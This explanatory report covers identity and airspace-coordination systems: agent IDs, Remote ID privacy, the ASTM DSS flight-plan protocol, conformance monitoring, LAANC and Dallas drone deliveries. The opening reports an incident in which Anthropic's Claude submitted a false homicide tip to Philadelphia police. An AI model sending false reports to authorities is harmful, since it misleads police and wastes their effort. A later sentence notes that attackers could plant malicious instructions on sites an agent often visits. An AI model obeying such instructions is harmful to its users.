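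Police found the tip only after Anthropic told them about it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28. Anthropic says it notified the police on October 8, but CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date as October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

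An ID could have helped here. Anthropic controlled the model and had no apparent reason to conceal it, so the company could have signed the request. The police website could then have rejected the tip automatically or labelled it as coming from an AI model, but only if the site had software that checks for IDs. Similarly, a Remote ID broadcast helps only an officer who has a receiver and knows what to do with the information.

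It is less certain that an ID would have shortened the delay. Going by the date the police gave, 81 days passed between the tip and the notification, and for the first 72, Anthropic did not know about the tip either. If the website had only stored the ID with the message, the ID would have sat unread among the spam. An automatic report from the website to Anthropic could have cut the delay to minutes, but someone would have had to set that up as well.

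### Surveillance and exclusion

An agent ID could reveal far more about a person than Remote ID does. When a federal appeals court upheld the Remote ID rule in 2022, it relied partly on drone flights being short and occasional. A personal agent might handle someone's shopping, travel, medical appointments and messages every day. If a US law required all such agents to carry a permanent ID, the government would find it harder to defend the law on the same grounds.

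Websites could use a permanent ID much as they use cookies, to follow an agent from site to site and build a profile of its user. The times and details of an agent's activity may be enough to identify its user even without a name. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could steal a company's database of users and IDs, that an overreaching government could demand it, and that less anonymity could endanger whistleblowers. An attacker who uses IDs to learn which sites an agent often visits can also plant malicious instructions there.

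Pseudonyms are the most common answer to privacy concerns about agent IDs. If an agent used a different identifier at each site (a pairwise identifier), sites could not match their records by ID, though they could still match many customers by delivery address or payment card. The registry would still know the principal behind each identifier. The ACLU made much the same objection to drones' session IDs.

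Allowing disclosure only through legal process is meant to address this, but how well it works depends on the courts and on whether the rules stay the same. In 2022, the appeals court was reassured by the limits on police access to drone owners' details, but the FAA relaxed them only 14 months later. The FAA had a good reason, since police could do little with Remote ID under the old limits. An escrow holding the identities of agents' principals could face the same pressure to relax its limits after the first serious crime, and in a country without independent courts it would offer little protection from the start.

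A third reply is to require IDs only when an agent does something consequential. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to a person needing identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Their examples of higher-risk activities are opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. Chan and colleagues would start with large financial transactions and services that let AI systems contact people. This is the most convincing reply because it limits how much information exists for anyone to steal or demand.

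The other main objection is that IDs could exclude people. Those who run their own agents could be locked out of services or forced to switch to a large company's agent. Sites might also attach scores to IDs and refuse customers whose activity resembles fraud, even if they are innocent. If agents with IDs come to deal mainly with each other, agents without them will have fewer others to deal with, and an officially voluntary ID will be required in practice.

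Chan and colleagues therefore recommended limited experiments in 2024, in which sites could slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in. That would protect people who run their own agents, provided the slower service remains usable. People who use no agent at all would be harder to protect. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that an ID system may create friction for humans who have to prove that they are not agents. This is a nuisance on a shopping site, but it could deter someone with a genuine tip from using a police tip line, which may depend on witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

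## How do rival drone operators share airspace without a central controller?

Rival drone operators can share airspace by comparing their flight plans before take-off. Each operator's service supplier keeps its own customers' plans. The supplier uses a shared index, the Discovery and Synchronization Service (DSS), to find out which other suppliers have plans in the same area, then gets the details from them directly. The DSS accepts a new plan only if the supplier has the latest version of every plan nearby, which stops two suppliers from reserving the same space without knowing it. The DSS does not check for overlaps itself, so the system depends on suppliers doing this properly. It also depends on nearly all operators taking part.

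The design comes from ASTM International's F3548-21, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). ASTM, a standards organisation, also wrote the F3411 standard for Remote ID. *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024) credits industry with creating the Discovery and Synchronization Service (DSS) to meet a need that NASA had identified. InterUSS, an open-source Linux Foundation project, maintains free software for the DSS.

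### Turning a flight into blocks of airspace

Suppliers exchange flight plans as operational intents, which consist of blocks of airspace. Each block has horizontal boundaries, a lower and an upper altitude, and a start and an end time, which are the earliest the drone might enter the block and the latest it might leave. A delivery flight usually needs a chain of overlapping blocks along its route. A drone photographing a field can use one block for the whole flight, and its operator doesn't have to declare a path inside it.

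The blocks must be large enough that the drone stays inside them nearly all the time. A supplier can calculate their width from three sources of error: how precisely the route is defined, how closely the drone follows it, and how accurately the drone measures its own position. Extra time at each end allows for wind and late departures. Blocks that are too large waste airspace, while a long series of small ones takes more computing to check. ASTM limits the total number of corners in a plan to keep that computing manageable.

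Because suppliers share blocks of airspace and not just routes, only one supplier has to know how accurately a particular drone flies. If they shared only routes, every supplier would need performance data on everyone else's drones to decide how much room to leave, and two suppliers might reach different answers. Sharing blocks also lets an operator that buys better navigation equipment declare narrower blocks without the other suppliers having to change anything.

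Strategic conflict detection checks for conflicts between flight plans before take-off. Two plans conflict if a block in one shares at least one point with a block in the other and the times of those blocks overlap. Two drones can therefore pass through the same spot at different times, or fly one above the other at the same time, without a conflict.

### From query to acceptance

A supplier plans a flight as follows:

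1. It turns the proposed flight into blocks.
2. It asks the DSS which plans exist in that area at that time. For each one, the DSS returns a short reference with the plan's identifier, its start and end times, and the web address of the supplier that holds it.
3. It requests the full plan from each of those suppliers. The reply contains the exact blocks and the plan's current version code, a string of characters that changes whenever the plan does.
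4. It compares its own blocks with the others. If it finds a conflict that the regulator does not allow, it changes its plan and checks again.
5. It submits a reference for the new plan to the DSS, along with the version codes of all the plans it consulted.
6. The DSS compares those codes with its records. If one is missing or out of date, the DSS rejects the submission and lists the plans concerned. Otherwise, it records the reference and issues a version code for the new plan.

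The DSS stores only the approximate location of each flight. Rios describes a map divided into grid cells, where each cell lists its flights and how to contact their suppliers. Two drones at opposite ends of a cell can therefore turn up in the same search. These false matches lead to a few extra requests, but the search never misses a real overlap.

F3548-21 deliberately covers only conflict detection. Suppliers can find a clear route however they like, which leaves room for better methods. If no clear route exists, the flight cannot go ahead as planned. The regulator decides whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If they may not, the operator that planned first keeps the airspace.

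### An example with two deliveries

Suppose a pharmacy and a pizzeria both want to fly a delivery across the same park. They use different suppliers, their flights have equal priority, and the regulator does not allow flights to overlap. The pharmacy's drone would cross the park between 14:05 and 14:07 at 200 to 260 feet. The pizzeria's would cross between 14:06 and 14:08 at 220 to 280 feet. Both suppliers start planning at 13:58.

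| Time | Pharmacy's supplier | Pizzeria's supplier | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58:00 | Asks for plans in the area | Asks for plans in the area | Finds none |
| 13:58:03 | Submits its plan with no codes | Still planning | Accepts the plan and issues code P1 |
| 13:58:04 | Waits for take-off | Submits its plan with no codes | Rejects the plan and lists the pharmacy's |
| 13:58:05 | Sends its full plan and code P1 | Requests the pharmacy's plan and finds an overlap | Takes no part |
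| 13:58:08 | Waits for take-off | Moves its block to 280–340 feet and submits the new plan with P1 | Accepts the plan and issues code Z1 |

The original plans overlapped for one minute, from 14:06 to 14:07, between 220 and 260 feet. The pizzeria's supplier could not fix this by raising the bottom of its block to exactly 260 feet, because blocks that share a boundary still conflict. It could have kept the original altitude and delayed the crossing until after 14:07.

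Now suppose the pharmacy's supplier had moved its block up to 260–320 feet at 13:58:06, just after sending the old plan. The DSS would have replaced P1 with a new code, P2. It would then have rejected the pizzeria's second submission because P1 was out of date. The pizzeria's supplier would have had to fetch the pharmacy's plan again and look for another route.

Each supplier must submit current codes again just before take-off, when it changes its plan's status from "accepted" to "activated". This catches any plan the supplier has missed since its first submission.

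### Why two suppliers cannot unknowingly claim the same space

Without version codes, both suppliers in the example would have found the park empty and then registered overlapping plans. The risk comes from the few seconds between looking for other plans and submitting a new one. The DSS removes this risk by checking the codes when a plan is submitted and treating competing submissions as if they had arrived one after the other.

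If two accepted plans overlap, the supplier whose plan was accepted second must have had the first plan's current code, because the DSS would otherwise have rejected its plan. If that supplier followed the procedure, it also had the first plan's blocks and could see the overlap. The same reasoning covers later changes, because a supplier also needs current codes to alter an accepted plan.

Database engineers call this approach optimistic concurrency control. No supplier locks the airspace while planning a flight, so one whose software crashes halfway through does not hold up the others. The drawback is that attempts are wasted when an area is busy, and a slow supplier could lose to faster ones several times in a row. F3548-21 contains no fairness rules, although it requires suppliers to log data that could inform such rules. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic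 Management (UTM)* (2023) lists fairness, priority and negotiation among the topics for the next edition.

The supplier has to apply the rule against overlaps itself, because the DSS will accept an overlapping plan that comes with the correct version codes. One of InterUSS's automated tests submits a plan that overlaps two others, with the correct codes for both, and the DSS passes by accepting it. The DSS could not judge the overlap anyway, because it does not have the exact blocks. Some regulators may also permit overlaps, for example between hobbyists who keep their drones in sight.

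### Subscriptions and notifications

A supplier also needs to learn about plans that appear after its own, so it uses a subscription, which is a request to be notified when anyone adds, changes or deletes a plan within a given area and time. Every operational intent must have a subscription that covers it, and the DSS will not let a supplier delete a subscription while one of its plans depends on it.

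Suppliers notify each other of changes directly. When the DSS accepts a change, it replies to the supplier that made it with a list of the suppliers that have subscriptions in the affected area, and that supplier sends them the details. In the example, the pizzeria's supplier would learn that the pharmacy's supplier had a subscription covering the park, and would send it the new plan. Suppliers use the same method to warn each other when a drone leaves its declared blocks.

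Temporary airspace restrictions work similarly. If an authorised body closes the airspace around a fire, its supplier registers the restriction in the DSS and notifies the other suppliers whose plans it affects. Those suppliers must inform their operators, who are responsible for complying.

InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization* presents the design as protecting the privacy of operators and their customers, because the DSS neither stores nor processes flight details. The design offers less protection against competitors, since a supplier can subscribe to an area where it has no flights and would then receive other companies' plans there.

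### Access tokens

Suppliers exchange this information over the public internet, so every request to the DSS or to another supplier must carry an access token. An authorisation server issues and signs the token, which identifies the supplier and its permissions and expires within an hour. The token normally also identifies the system that should receive it, so that a dishonest supplier can't take a token from an incoming request and use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere.

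The DSS uses the token to identify the calling supplier, and it lets suppliers change only their own plans. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) describes a six-supplier trial of the ASTM standard that finished in April 2023. Industry ran the authorisation server for exchanges between suppliers, a job that government bodies had done in earlier trials.

### Several copies of the DSS

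If the DSS ran on one company's servers, a failure there could stop everyone from planning flights. Several organisations can therefore each host a copy, and the copies form a pool. A supplier gets the same answer from any copy and can switch if one fails. According to InterUSS's *DSS Pooling (CockroachDB)*, each region, usually a country, should have exactly one pool for real flights, although it may have another for testing.

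Rios wrote his note partly because people in meetings used "multiple DSSs" to mean different things. Several copies of the DSS in one pool share a single set of records, but two separate pools would each have their own records and would have to keep each other informed. Rios compares separate pools to prisoners in different cells who play chess on their own boards by calling out their moves, which can work but makes mistakes easy.

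CockroachDB, a database that runs on many machines at once, keeps the copies consistent. A majority of the machines that hold a record must agree on each change to it, so if a network failure splits the pool, two halves cannot both accept plans for the same airspace. A part without a majority must stop accepting changes, which may delay flights but does not create hidden conflicts. InterUSS therefore warns hosts never to take down more than half of the machines at once.

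Each host in a pool issues its own security certificates, and every other host must install a newcomer's certificate before the newcomer can connect. InterUSS recommends no more than seven copies, because performance suffers with more. Unmanned Airspace reports in *InterUSS focus group turns its attention to DSS performance and scalability* that InterUSS is also looking for ways to handle more traffic. One option is to have the DSS software itself keep the copies in agreement, using a method based on Raft, a procedure for getting several computers to agree on the order of changes.

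Extra copies of the DSS do not help when a supplier fails, because only that supplier has the full details of its plans. Other suppliers can still see from the DSS that a plan exists but cannot fetch its blocks. F3548-21 lets an arbiter mark the failed supplier as down, which restricts what it can do in the DSS. In 2023, the FAA listed this arbitration among the parts of the standard that still needed work.

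### The tests a supplier must pass

Suppliers depend on one another's software, so they need some assurance that it works before they use it for real flights. InterUSS provides an automated test suite that simulates other suppliers, sends requests and checks the responses.

InterUSS's tests for the DSS check that it refuses changes with missing or incorrect version codes. They also try to alter one supplier's plan with another supplier's credentials, and they create a plan through one copy of the DSS to check that the other copies return the same information.

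The suite also tests suppliers. It sends a supplier a request to plan a flight through space that another flight of equal priority already holds, then a request to move an existing flight into such a space. The supplier should refuse both. In another test, a simulated supplier sends invalid data about its flight, and the real supplier should not plan a nearby flight as if the data were valid. In other scenarios, the supplier holding a conflicting plan is offline.

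Clark (2024) reported that suppliers in the Dallas–Fort Worth area used the InterUSS test suite and had to pass qualification tests before testing as a group. Clark manages the InterUSS programme and has an interest in promoting it, but the FAA also found in its field trial that automated testing was effective for verifying suppliers' functions.

These tests can find faulty software, but a supplier that passes them all could still submit false plans in the correct format. InterUSS also writes both the tests and a widely used version of the DSS, so if it misread the standard, the same mistake could appear in both.

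### What the design assumes

The system separates only the drones that take part in it. It covers a crewed aircraft only if someone registers the aircraft's planned airspace as a restriction. Operators also need a fairly reliable internet connection. NASA treats this kind of planning as the first layer of protection against collisions, and other methods must handle drones that come too close in flight.

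ASTM estimates that comparing flight plans in advance makes midair collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate comes from a safety analysis rather than accident records, and it depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones stray from their plans.

Coordination prevents collisions only when both drones take part, so high participation is essential. If 90% of drones take part and drones meet at random, both will be participants in 81% of encounters (0.9 × 0.9). Even if coordination prevented every collision in those encounters, it would not affect the other 19%, so collisions would fall only about fivefold. A hundredfold reduction would require about 99.5% participation.

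Suppliers must also report truthfully. An operator could declare blocks too small for its drone, or reserve a large area to keep competitors out. Suppliers can detect the first problem by comparing drones' positions with their plans over many flights. The second is harder to spot, because a drone in an oversized block always stays within its plan.

Finally, suppliers need to be able to compute a conflict from positions and times alone. Given the same two plans, every supplier's software should reach the same answer, whatever the flights are for. This works because the system deals with only one kind of harm, two drones occupying the same space. The DSS would not report a conflict if ten delivery drones passed over one house in an hour, even if the residents objected to the noise.

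### Comparison with a single manager

An alternative is to have one manager hold all the plans and approve each new one. *SkyTrakx* (Hsieh, Sibai and colleagues, 2020) presents a formal model of such a system and software to simulate it. A drone sends the manager the blocks it wants, and the manager approves them only if they don't overlap with any other drone's blocks. After reaching its destination, the drone releases the blocks it no longer needs.

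The researchers proved that the blocks the drones are following never overlap, as long as no drone leaves its own. The proof has two steps. First, the manager's records contain no overlaps, because it adds a block only after checking that it overlaps no others, and releasing a block cannot create an overlap. Second, each drone follows only blocks in those records. A proof assistant verified the first step automatically, but the researchers proved the second by hand because the software could not model continuous time or communication delays.

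They also proved that a drone can always get approval by delaying its whole plan until every other drone is due to have reached its final position, provided its route avoids the places where the others have stopped. Otherwise, a drone parked in a narrow passage could block it forever. F3548-21 offers no such guarantee, and a supplier that cannot find a clear route has to give up or try again later.

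Hsieh and colleagues then simulated up to ten drones and compared large blocks with smaller, shorter ones. When ten drones followed the same loop, smaller blocks cut the total time from 486 seconds to 169, because the drones spent less time waiting for one another. But the manager had to check about five times as many blocks per second. Suppliers that use the DSS face the same trade-off, although they divide the checking among themselves.

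A single manager examines the blocks and can refuse an overlap, so the other participants only have to trust the manager's check. With the DSS, they have to trust every supplier to make its own check, but no company needs to hold everyone's flight plans, and the regulator does not have to choose one to run the system. Rios reports that avoiding the need to "pick a winner" was one reason for letting several organisations host the DSS. Hsieh and colleagues left coordination between several managers for future work.

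## What happens when a drone departs from its declared plan?

Under ASTM's F3548-21 standard, a drone that leaves its declared blocks of airspace becomes "nonconforming", and its service supplier warns other suppliers with flights nearby. If the drone can't return in time, it becomes "contingent" and is not allowed to resume its plan. The FAA designed its Dallas-area evaluation to start without these live warnings, and it is unclear whether suppliers there have added them since. Instead, the operator's own supplier, which may be the same company, checks afterwards whether the operator's drones stayed inside their blocks for enough of their flight time, typically 95%.

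### The states of a flight

ASTM gives every flight plan one state at a time.

| State | What it means | What leads to it | What other suppliers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The supplier has checked the plan against others and shared it | Successful planning | The blocks, if they have an interest in the area |
| Activated | The flight is using its blocks | The operator reports that it is starting, or the drone moves | The blocks, but not the drone's live position |
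| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its blocks, or its supplier has lost track of it | The drone strays, stops reporting its position, or tries to start early, late or in the wrong place | A warning and an extra block; they can also ask for the live position |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer follow its plan | The operator declares a problem, the supplier detects a loss of control, or the drone stays nonconforming too long | A warning and new blocks; they can also ask for the live position |

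A nonconforming flight can return to the activated state, but a contingent flight can only end. When any flight ends, its supplier deletes the plan from the system.

The extra blocks show where a stray drone might go. Unlike the blocks in an ordinary plan, they may overlap other flights' blocks, because a supplier has to report the danger even when someone else has reserved the space. Suppliers must plan new flights around the extra blocks. Operators whose drones are already in the area decide for themselves whether to change course, land or carry on.

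If an operator loses control of a drone, the operator's supplier may have to mark everywhere the drone could still reach. A drone flying at 30 miles an hour with ten minutes of battery left could reach anywhere within 5 miles, an area of about 78 square miles.

### A drone blown outside its block

Suppose a pharmacy's drone is crossing a park along the middle of a block of airspace 100 feet wide. A surveyor's drone is photographing a playing field to the north at the same height, and its block starts 30 feet from the edge of the pharmacy's. A gust pushes the pharmacy's drone 70 feet north of its route, which puts it 20 feet outside its own block and 10 feet short of the surveyor's.

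The pharmacy's supplier sees this from the drone's position reports and marks the flight nonconforming. It adds a temporary block that extends 60 feet north of the original one, in case the drone drifts further. The temporary block overlaps the surveyor's block by 30 feet, so the surveyor's supplier receives a warning. It asks for the position of the pharmacy's drone and alerts the surveyor, who moves to the far side of the field. Once the pharmacy's drone is back on its route, the pharmacy's supplier removes the temporary block, returns the flight to the activated state and tells the surveyor's supplier.

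If the gust had also damaged a motor, the drone might not have made it back. Its supplier would then have marked the flight contingent and replaced all the drone's blocks with one covering the area where it was likely to come down.

These warnings would not reliably prevent a collision between drones this close together. A drone drifting at 10 miles an hour would cross the 30-foot gap in about two seconds. The ASTM standard does not cover last-moment avoidance, and ASTM takes no position on whether the warnings are useful for it. The warnings are more useful to operators whose drones are farther away or still on the ground.

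### Live warnings and aggregate monitoring

ASTM calls the live service "conformance monitoring for situational awareness." The supplier normally compares the drone's reported positions with its planned blocks of airspace, but operators can use other methods if the regulator approves. For example, someone inspecting the inside of a transmission tower, where the radio link may fail, could watch the drone and report any departure manually.

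Aggregate monitoring checks after the flight whether an operator's blocks are realistic, so it doesn't warn anyone in the air. It is needed because comparing plans before take-off does little good if the drones don't follow them. The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), a form for assessing suppliers, sets out ASTM's requirements for this service. After every flight, the supplier reviews either a set number of days or a set number of the operator's flight hours, whichever includes more flights. If the operator falls short, the supplier must send it the results. The cause might be badly drawn blocks, wrong assumptions about the drone's performance, or poor operating procedures.

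Drones must usually spend at least 95% of their flight time inside their blocks, according to *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025). A drone on a 20-minute flight could therefore spend up to one minute outside. If this were the only test, an operator could pass with 95 flights entirely inside their blocks and five of the same length entirely outside. ASTM also expects drones to leave their blocks only rarely, however short each departure is.

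### How large to make a block

A smaller block leaves room for more flights, but the drone will go outside it more often, which sets off live warnings and may cause the operator to fail the aggregate check.

Suppose a drone's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 feet. A block 98 feet wide would contain the drone 95% of the time. A block half as wide would leave it outside for about a third of the flight, and a block about 165 feet wide would contain it 99.9% of the time. Real errors don't follow a bell curve this closely, since a strong wind can push a drone the same way for minutes.

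The drone also has to be at the right height at the right time. If it stayed within each of its width, height and timing limits 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would stay within all three only 86% of the time. To reach 95% overall, it would have to stay within each limit about 98.3% of the time.

In *Foundational Simulation Modules for Future CMSA Safety Benefit Assessments*, De Alvear Cárdenas, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use real or simulated flights to calculate block sizes that meet the 95% requirement. They found that neighbouring blocks along a route have to overlap. The blocks overlap in time if they all have the same length, because the drone may reach the next block early or late, and in space if they all last equally long.

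ASTM intends blocks to be no larger than safety requires. But an operator worried about failing the aggregate check has a reason to declare more airspace than it needs, and much of the burden falls on operators who plan later.

### When planning alone is not enough

Xue and colleagues, a team led from NASA's Ames Research Center, calculated when flight planning needs support from live monitoring. In their model, planning prevents every collision between drones as long as all the drones' blocks are accurate. When a drone goes off course, its remaining blocks are wrong until someone updates them.

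If *p* is the chance that a flight goes off course and *m* is the number of flights an hour, the share of planning's safety benefit that remains is approximately:

(1 − *p*/2)^(*m*(*m* − 1))

The chance is halved because a drone that goes off course does so, on average, halfway through its flight, which makes about half its blocks wrong. The exponent reflects the number of pairs of flights, since both drones in a pair need accurate blocks, and it grows roughly with the square of the traffic.

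The researchers assumed a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 without planning and a target of 1 in 10 million, so planning has to remove 99.9% of the risk. At two flights an hour, their formula allows about one flight in 1,000 to go off course. At ten flights an hour, it allows one in 45,000, and at 100, one in 5 million.

These limits are probably too strict for many places, because the model counts every pair of flights in the same hour, even if the drones never come near each other. The model also assumes that live monitoring updates the blocks instantly and that operators then resolve every conflict immediately. It can therefore suggest where planning falls short, but not how well real warnings would compensate.

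The need for live warnings also depends on how much risk to people on the ground is acceptable. Xue and colleagues considered a target equivalent to 766 injuries a year, assuming 10,000 flights an hour for 14 hours a day. Planning alone met that target everywhere except over a dense crowd. With a target of about ten injuries a year, planning alone was not enough even in rural areas if drones went off course too often.

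### What the FAA left out in Dallas

The FAA's November 2023 briefing, *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation*, set out the plan for the Dallas area. Suppliers would begin with aggregate monitoring and no live warning service. The FAA would use the evaluation to test the safety case for comparing plans and to develop a safety case for live warnings. An FAA briefing with the same title two months earlier had left open whether the evaluation would include one form of monitoring or both.

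Suppliers had already tried conformance monitoring in the FAA field test. The live service has more requirements than aggregate monitoring does. Xue and colleagues count 25 in the standard for the live service and three for aggregate monitoring.

Without live warnings, suppliers also cannot use two of the four states, nonconforming and contingent. The FAA form from October 2024 allows a supplier to mark a flight as either one only if it provides the live service, abbreviated CMSA, and notes that this does not apply "since no CMSA". If the pharmacy's drone had drifted under this arrangement, its plan would have stayed activated, and the surveyor's supplier would have received no warning through the system.

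Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, which summarises a report by Virginia Tech's drone test site, confirms that suppliers in North Texas put plan comparison and aggregate monitoring into service. The test site listed further functions as a next step. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* page describes its approvals for these suppliers as covering strategic deconfliction, which means separating flights by planning, and doesn't mention live warnings. In September 2025, De Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues were still building simulation tools for a future study of the live service's safety benefit. Suppliers could still have added live warnings later, or companies could have arranged them privately. The results companies have published from Dallas, as reported by Unmanned Airspace, cover conflicts between plans, not how often drones left them.

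Live warnings may become part of US regulation. The FAA's proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would make conformance monitoring a condition for flying in controlled airspace and over more densely populated areas, according to TTP's *FAA’s BVLOS NPRM*. DroneLife reports that the proposal also provides for alerts to other operators in the airspace when a flight goes wrong. The final rule was still under federal review on December 3, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

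### Suppliers that monitor their own customers

An operator's supplier decides whether the operator's drones are following their plans. A supplier that reports many departures may annoy a paying customer. Some operators are also their own suppliers. Wing and Zipline, two of the first four companies the FAA accepted as suppliers, fly delivery drones themselves.

Other suppliers have little chance to notice a problem. Under ASTM's standard, they can ask for a drone's live position only while its flight is marked nonconforming or contingent. The drone's own supplier normally sets that state, so it can avoid sharing the position by not declaring a departure. When an operator fails the aggregate check, none of the service's three requirements makes the supplier tell the regulator or anyone else besides the operator.

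Operators do have some reason to be honest, since a collision would destroy their own drone as well as the other one. Besides automated testing, the FAA lists several checks in its evaluation form:

- Suppliers should keep service data, including drones' tracked positions, for at least 45 days and give it to the FAA within three business days of a request.
- The FAA should have a way to monitor or test the service itself.
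- Records should be detailed enough to reconstruct an incident.

These checks should help investigators after a crash, but they are less useful for finding an operator that routinely strays from its plans without hitting anything. To find one, someone at the FAA would have to ask for the data within 45 days and compare it with the plans. The form is guidance, so suppliers can propose other ways to show they meet it. The FAA's example of acceptable evidence for detecting persistent problems with an operator's conformance is an "averment", a declaration by the supplier. The FAA also stresses that its approval process does not certify suppliers.

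The proposed BVLOS rule would go further by requiring suppliers to get certificates and placing them under FAA regulation, as FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains. Operators could still monitor themselves if they met the same requirements.

Someone with a Remote ID receiver near a delivery route could independently check the positions that drones broadcast against their declared blocks. The permitted error of 100 feet would hide small departures, but not repeated large ones.

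### DJI's removal of geofencing

Geofencing is meant to prevent departures, which monitoring detects only after they have begun. The software compares a drone's position with a map and stops the drone from taking off in a restricted area or flying into one. DJI began building such limits into its drones in 2013, although the FAA did not require them.

On January 13, 2025, DJI announced that it was removing these limits for US pilots. Its app would instead warn pilots about restricted areas, and they could dismiss the warning and fly on. The company had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier. It argued that operators bear final responsibility for their flights and that aviation authorities now published and enforced their own restrictions.

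Under the old system, police, firefighters and businesses with permission to fly in a restricted area still had to ask DJI to unlock their drones, which could delay urgent work. But the system stopped people who had never read the rules, and they are the least likely to use a UTM service that would monitor them. DJI announced the change four days after the Los Angeles wildfire collision. No public study appears to have compared flights into restricted areas before and after the change.

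Even with geofencing, operators would have needed conformance monitoring. DJI's map showed restricted areas, not the blocks of airspace that operators had declared for each flight, so it could not keep two delivery drones apart. Software also cannot hold a drone in place against a strong enough gust. ASTM's standard lets operators combine the two approaches if the regulator approves. A drone could monitor itself, correct its own course and avoid other aircraft, and the operator might need to tell its supplier only when that equipment failed.

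## How did shared drone traffic systems fare in practice?

LAANC, the service that gives US drone pilots permission to fly near airports, spread quickly because it immediately saves each pilot time. In the Dallas area, two rival delivery companies have used UTM to share airspace daily since May 2025. They report no conflicts, but their figures cannot show how often drones came close to each other. Neither service keeps drones away from crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The European Union wrote a full legal framework in advance and, by one account, has not yet opened any airspace under it.

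### How LAANC grants permission

Before LAANC, FAA staff reviewed each request to fly near an airport by hand, and pilots could wait weeks for an answer, according to the FAA (2022). Now a pilot opens an app from an approved supplier and enters the flight details. According to FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)*, the data used to check each request include facility maps, which set an altitude limit for each piece of airspace, and any temporary restrictions. If the request passes, the pilot gets permission almost immediately. The pilot does not normally have to tell the control tower, but must still check the weather and obey all other airspace restrictions.

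LAANC informs air traffic staff of drone flight approvals without requiring them to act. The FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs*, which sets out procedures for air traffic facilities, explains that LAANC sends each automatic approval to the facility's manager, who decides whether controllers need to know. The facility can withdraw an approval later, but the operator must acknowledge the withdrawal before it takes effect. If time is short, staff can phone the operator.

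Commercial pilots who want to fly above the altitude on the map, up to 400 feet, can apply through LAANC for individual approval from the air traffic manager. If the manager does not respond, the request expires three hours before the planned start. Facilities may not discuss requests with operators directly, so a pilot whose request is refused has to submit a new one, sometimes with only a standard reason as a guide. Recreational pilots cannot use LAANC for flights above the map's altitude.

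Twelve firms offer LAANC to the public, and five more have FAA approval but offer no public service. Pilots have relied heavily on one supplier, Aloft. Unmanned Airspace reported that Aloft had completed more than 1 million authorisations when the FAA had processed 1.6 million requests in total. An outage at Aloft would inconvenience many pilots, but they could apply through another supplier because all suppliers use the same FAA maps.

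### Why LAANC spread

The FAA had processed just over 22,000 LAANC requests by August 2018, according to *New Audit Announcements*. It issued its millionth authorisation in early 2022. The FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) forecasts about 925,000 LAANC requests a year until 2028 and about 45,000 through the agency's own web portal, so LAANC would handle about 95% of all requests.

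The FAA also estimates that applying takes five minutes through LAANC and 30 minutes through the portal. If all LAANC users had to switch to the portal, they would spend about 385,000 more hours a year on applications. Most pilots probably care more about the wait for an answer than the time spent applying.

LAANC was easy to adopt partly because the law already required pilots to get permission, and LAANC made getting it faster. Pilots also benefited no matter how many others used the system, because approval depends on the FAA's maps and not on what other pilots do. By contrast, a service that compares flight plans is of little use to an operator until others nearby have joined.

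LAANC also avoids the hardest part of coordination. An approval does not reserve airspace, so suppliers never have to exchange plans or decide who goes first.

The number of LAANC approvals shows that pilots want the service but doesn't show whether they obey its limits. LAANC does not track drones, so it could not detect the flights above the mapped altitudes that researchers later found in Remote ID data.

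### Two delivery companies in the Dallas suburbs

On July 30, 2024, the FAA (2024) announced that it had authorised Zipline and Wing to deliver packages beyond visual line of sight in the same airspace, using UTM to keep their drones apart. It called this a first for US aviation. All flights had to stay below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft.

The companies had built much of the system themselves. CANSO's *Scaling up drone operations* says the FAA asked operators to propose ways to reduce the risk of collisions between drones. Several of them already flew in Dallas or expected to, so they set up technical and operational committees there and agreed on shared principles. Their system did not depend on any government service or on data from air traffic control. CANSO, which represents air traffic control organisations, relies heavily on an interview with Reinaldo Negron, the head of UTM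 at Wing, so the account is partly a participant's.

In a June 2024 demonstration, Wing, ANRA Technologies and Manna Air Delivery flew in the same airspace using UTM, according to Wing (2025). A second demonstration that November included the police department of Arlington, Texas. Two commercial delivery services did not begin sharing airspace daily until May 2025, ten months after the FAA's announcement, and they were Wing and Flytrex rather than Wing and Zipline.

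Flytrex and Wing published results in June 2026 for flights in January and February. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, gives the main figures:

- The companies made about 8,000 delivery flights in overlapping airspace at two sites, Little Elm and Wylie.
- Both companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day.
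- The system deconflicted every flight plan, and there were no airspace conflicts.
- The number of flights a day rose by 215% from January to February.

In Little Elm, north of Dallas, Wing's routes regularly cross Flytrex's delivery area. In Wylie, Wing has a base 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The two sites together averaged about 260 flights a day, and the number was considerably higher by February because daily flights had roughly tripled. These conditions are far more demanding than NASA's early trials, but they involve only two companies, both with a strong interest in making the arrangement work.

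National figures are larger and harder to interpret. CANSO reports that UTM supported 500,000 US flights in the first five months of 2026, and that some 15 companies now make about 5,000 flights a day. Negron describes "100,000 flights per month of overlapping drone operations." That equals CANSO's monthly average for all UTM-supported flights, so he may be counting every flight that used the system, whether or not another company's drone was nearby. The two Dallas sites, where the companies' areas certainly overlapped, averaged about 4,000 flights a month.

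### What zero conflicts in 8,000 flights can show

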